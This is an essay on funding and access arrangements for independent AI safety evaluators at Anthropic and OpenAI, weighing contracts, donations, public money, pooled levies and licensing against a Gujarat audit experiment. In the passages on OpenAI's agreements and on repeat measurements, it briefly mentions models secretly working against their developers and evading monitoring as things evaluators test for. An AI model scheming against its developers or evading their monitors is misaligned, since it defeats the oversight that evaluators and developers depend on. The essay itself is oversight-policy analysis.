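A developer has power over an outside evaluator because it can pay the evaluator and decide whether to give it access. Anthropic pays Accenture to test its models, while METR uses money from its own donors to examine Anthropic. Other people want governments to pay, or want developers to pay into a common fund that someone else controls. Most of these proposals address payment, but only some address access.

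### Payment by contract

There is a good case that developers should pay for testing, since they create the need for it and can easily afford it. They can also sign a contract much faster than a legislature can set up a public fund. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic named Accenture six days later. The arrangement is also familiar, since most companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them.

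AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now because of the work's "importance and urgency", but that the company thinks "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term.

The main objection is that an evaluator may be lenient with a client to keep its business. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, a client that also paid it millions in consulting fees. The paper also cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias auditors in favour of management. Evaluators can also lose their independence by relying on one developer for most of their work, holding its shares or hoping for a job there.

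Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). Suppose a consultancy earns $5 million from testing a developer's models and $100 million from other work that depends on the developer. Even if the developer never made a threat, a 10% chance of losing that other work over a harsh report would mean an expected loss of $10 million, twice the testing fee.

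On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. They want embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions, which AFP quotes:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies.
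- They should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, although "significant" is open to interpretation. The third condition allows some fees, such as a fixed amount paid whatever the evaluator finds. But if a developer rehired only lenient evaluators, evaluators' future income would still depend on their findings.

Better contracts could reduce this problem. A developer could agree to a fixed fee for several years, give up the right to cancel over an unfavourable report, and let the evaluator publish without approval. These terms would protect the evaluator until the contract ended, when the developer would decide whether to renew it.

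### Access without fees

An evaluator that takes access and free tokens but no payment, as METR does, has no fee to lose. It can also keep testing a developer's public models even if the relationship breaks down.

METR has also negotiated strong terms at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators.

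| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's partnership is at an early stage and gives it more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

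At Anthropic, the evaluator that takes no fee has more freedom than the one the company pays. Refusing fees may not be the reason, because METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The terms also took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Refusing fees doesn't free an evaluator from depending on the developer for access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, each with a separate subject:

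- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
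- **Goodfire** is analysing models during training and will publish some of its findings.

According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

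Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

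With these limits, evaluators have far less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Higher fees or larger donations wouldn't remove the limits. Employees may also hesitate to speak freely with evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

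Developers can also offer to buy an evaluator, which could be worth far more to its owners than a fee. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might sell itself to the developer it examines has a conflict of interest even if it charges no fee.

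### Are donors any more independent?

Evaluators funded by donations may still have an indirect conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that donors have stakes in AI companies and that staff move between those companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran an AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now heads the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded the charities that paid for oil companies' inspectors.

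He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has raised a similar concern about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Bak-Coleman documents relationships but doesn't identify an evaluation that a donor changed. He would reply that public trust depends on whether evaluators appear independent, as well as on how they behave. Donors can reduce the problem by giving up any say over individual reports, and evaluators can reduce it by raising money from many unrelated sources. The criticism applies less to METR, which has a fairly broad group of donors, than to Epoch AI, which gets nearly all of its large donations from one grant-maker.

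A donor's interests may also be more complicated than a developer's. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might benefit from a lenient report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI. An evaluator that tests both companies should therefore use the same methods for each and publish them, so that outsiders can check whether it treats the companies differently.

### Public money

The best argument for state funding is that a government can require a developer to admit inspectors, which neither a donor nor a contractor can do. This argument follows from comparisons that both supporters and critics of embedded evaluators make. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bak-Coleman sees the model as borrowed from nuclear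 safety, where resident inspectors work at power plants.

In the United States, those inspectors work for regulators funded mostly by fees on the industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges the companies it licenses. The companies still pay, but they can't choose a more lenient inspector, withhold the fee after a bad report or refuse entry.

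A government may not want strict testing. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and has signalled that he doesn't want to slow the industry's growth. An evaluator that depended on his administration for funding could face pressure not to report a serious problem. Governments also have their own interests in AI, because they buy and promote it. Fees set by law would protect an evaluator's budget better than an annual grant, and testing by institutes in several countries would make it harder for one government to suppress a result.

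Recent American policy stops well short of this. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies voluntarily agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. According to CNBC, it was still unclear how these evaluators would be funded. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring the largest developers to commission audits from 2028. But a company that commissions an audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, so the law may not remove the conflict of interest.

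### Pooled funds and licences

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent board could choose the evaluators. The idea has an old precedent. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and this association became the first TÜV. TÜV organisations now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

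Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise almost $40 million a year, about three times what METR received in 2024. But if payments were voluntary, a developer could leave the pool after a harsh report, and if developers controlled its board, they could influence the choice of evaluators. A compulsory levy and a board without industry members would deal with both problems, though they would probably require a new law.

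Licensing is a lighter alternative. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' models. The state has since adopted standards for "independent verification organizations". Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators and give the others a reason to be honest, since they could lose their licences. But it doesn't determine who pays. If developers can choose any licensed evaluator, evaluators may compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies did this before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities.

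### The experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. The researchers randomly chose the rest for a new one, with four changes:

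1. Each plant received a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is fairly modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

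This is strong evidence that auditors can become much more honest when the company they inspect no longer chooses and pays them. But the researchers introduced pooled payment together with random assignment and repeat measurements, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pooled payment. A pool that let developers keep choosing their evaluators might therefore improve honesty much less.

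The effect may not be the same size in AI either. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, whereas evaluators such as METR publish much of their work and would damage their reputation if others caught them misreporting. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results nearly as often as Gujarat's auditors did.

Repeat measurements would work well for some AI tests. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model succeeds in 5% of runs on a set of cyberattacks, but the true rate is 30%. A second evaluator who repeated 36 randomly chosen runs would expect about 11 successes, rather than the two implied by the reported rate. At the $10 per run that UK AISI paid in its long cyber tests, this check would cost $360. A judgement about whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals would be much harder to check, because there is no agreed measurement to repeat.

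Random assignment would also need changes, because AI evaluators are less interchangeable than the auditors in Gujarat. SecureBio's biologists, for example, can't easily replace Goodfire's specialists in the internal workings of models. A board could still choose at random among the qualified evaluators in each field, or rotate them if there were only two or three.

The largest difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and the regulator that received the reports could punish or close a plant. This gave plants a reason to pollute less once the reports became accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic admit evaluators voluntarily and decide what those evaluators can see. A pooled fund would end developers' control over evaluators' income, but unless evaluators had a legal right of access, a developer could still turn away whichever one the board assigned.
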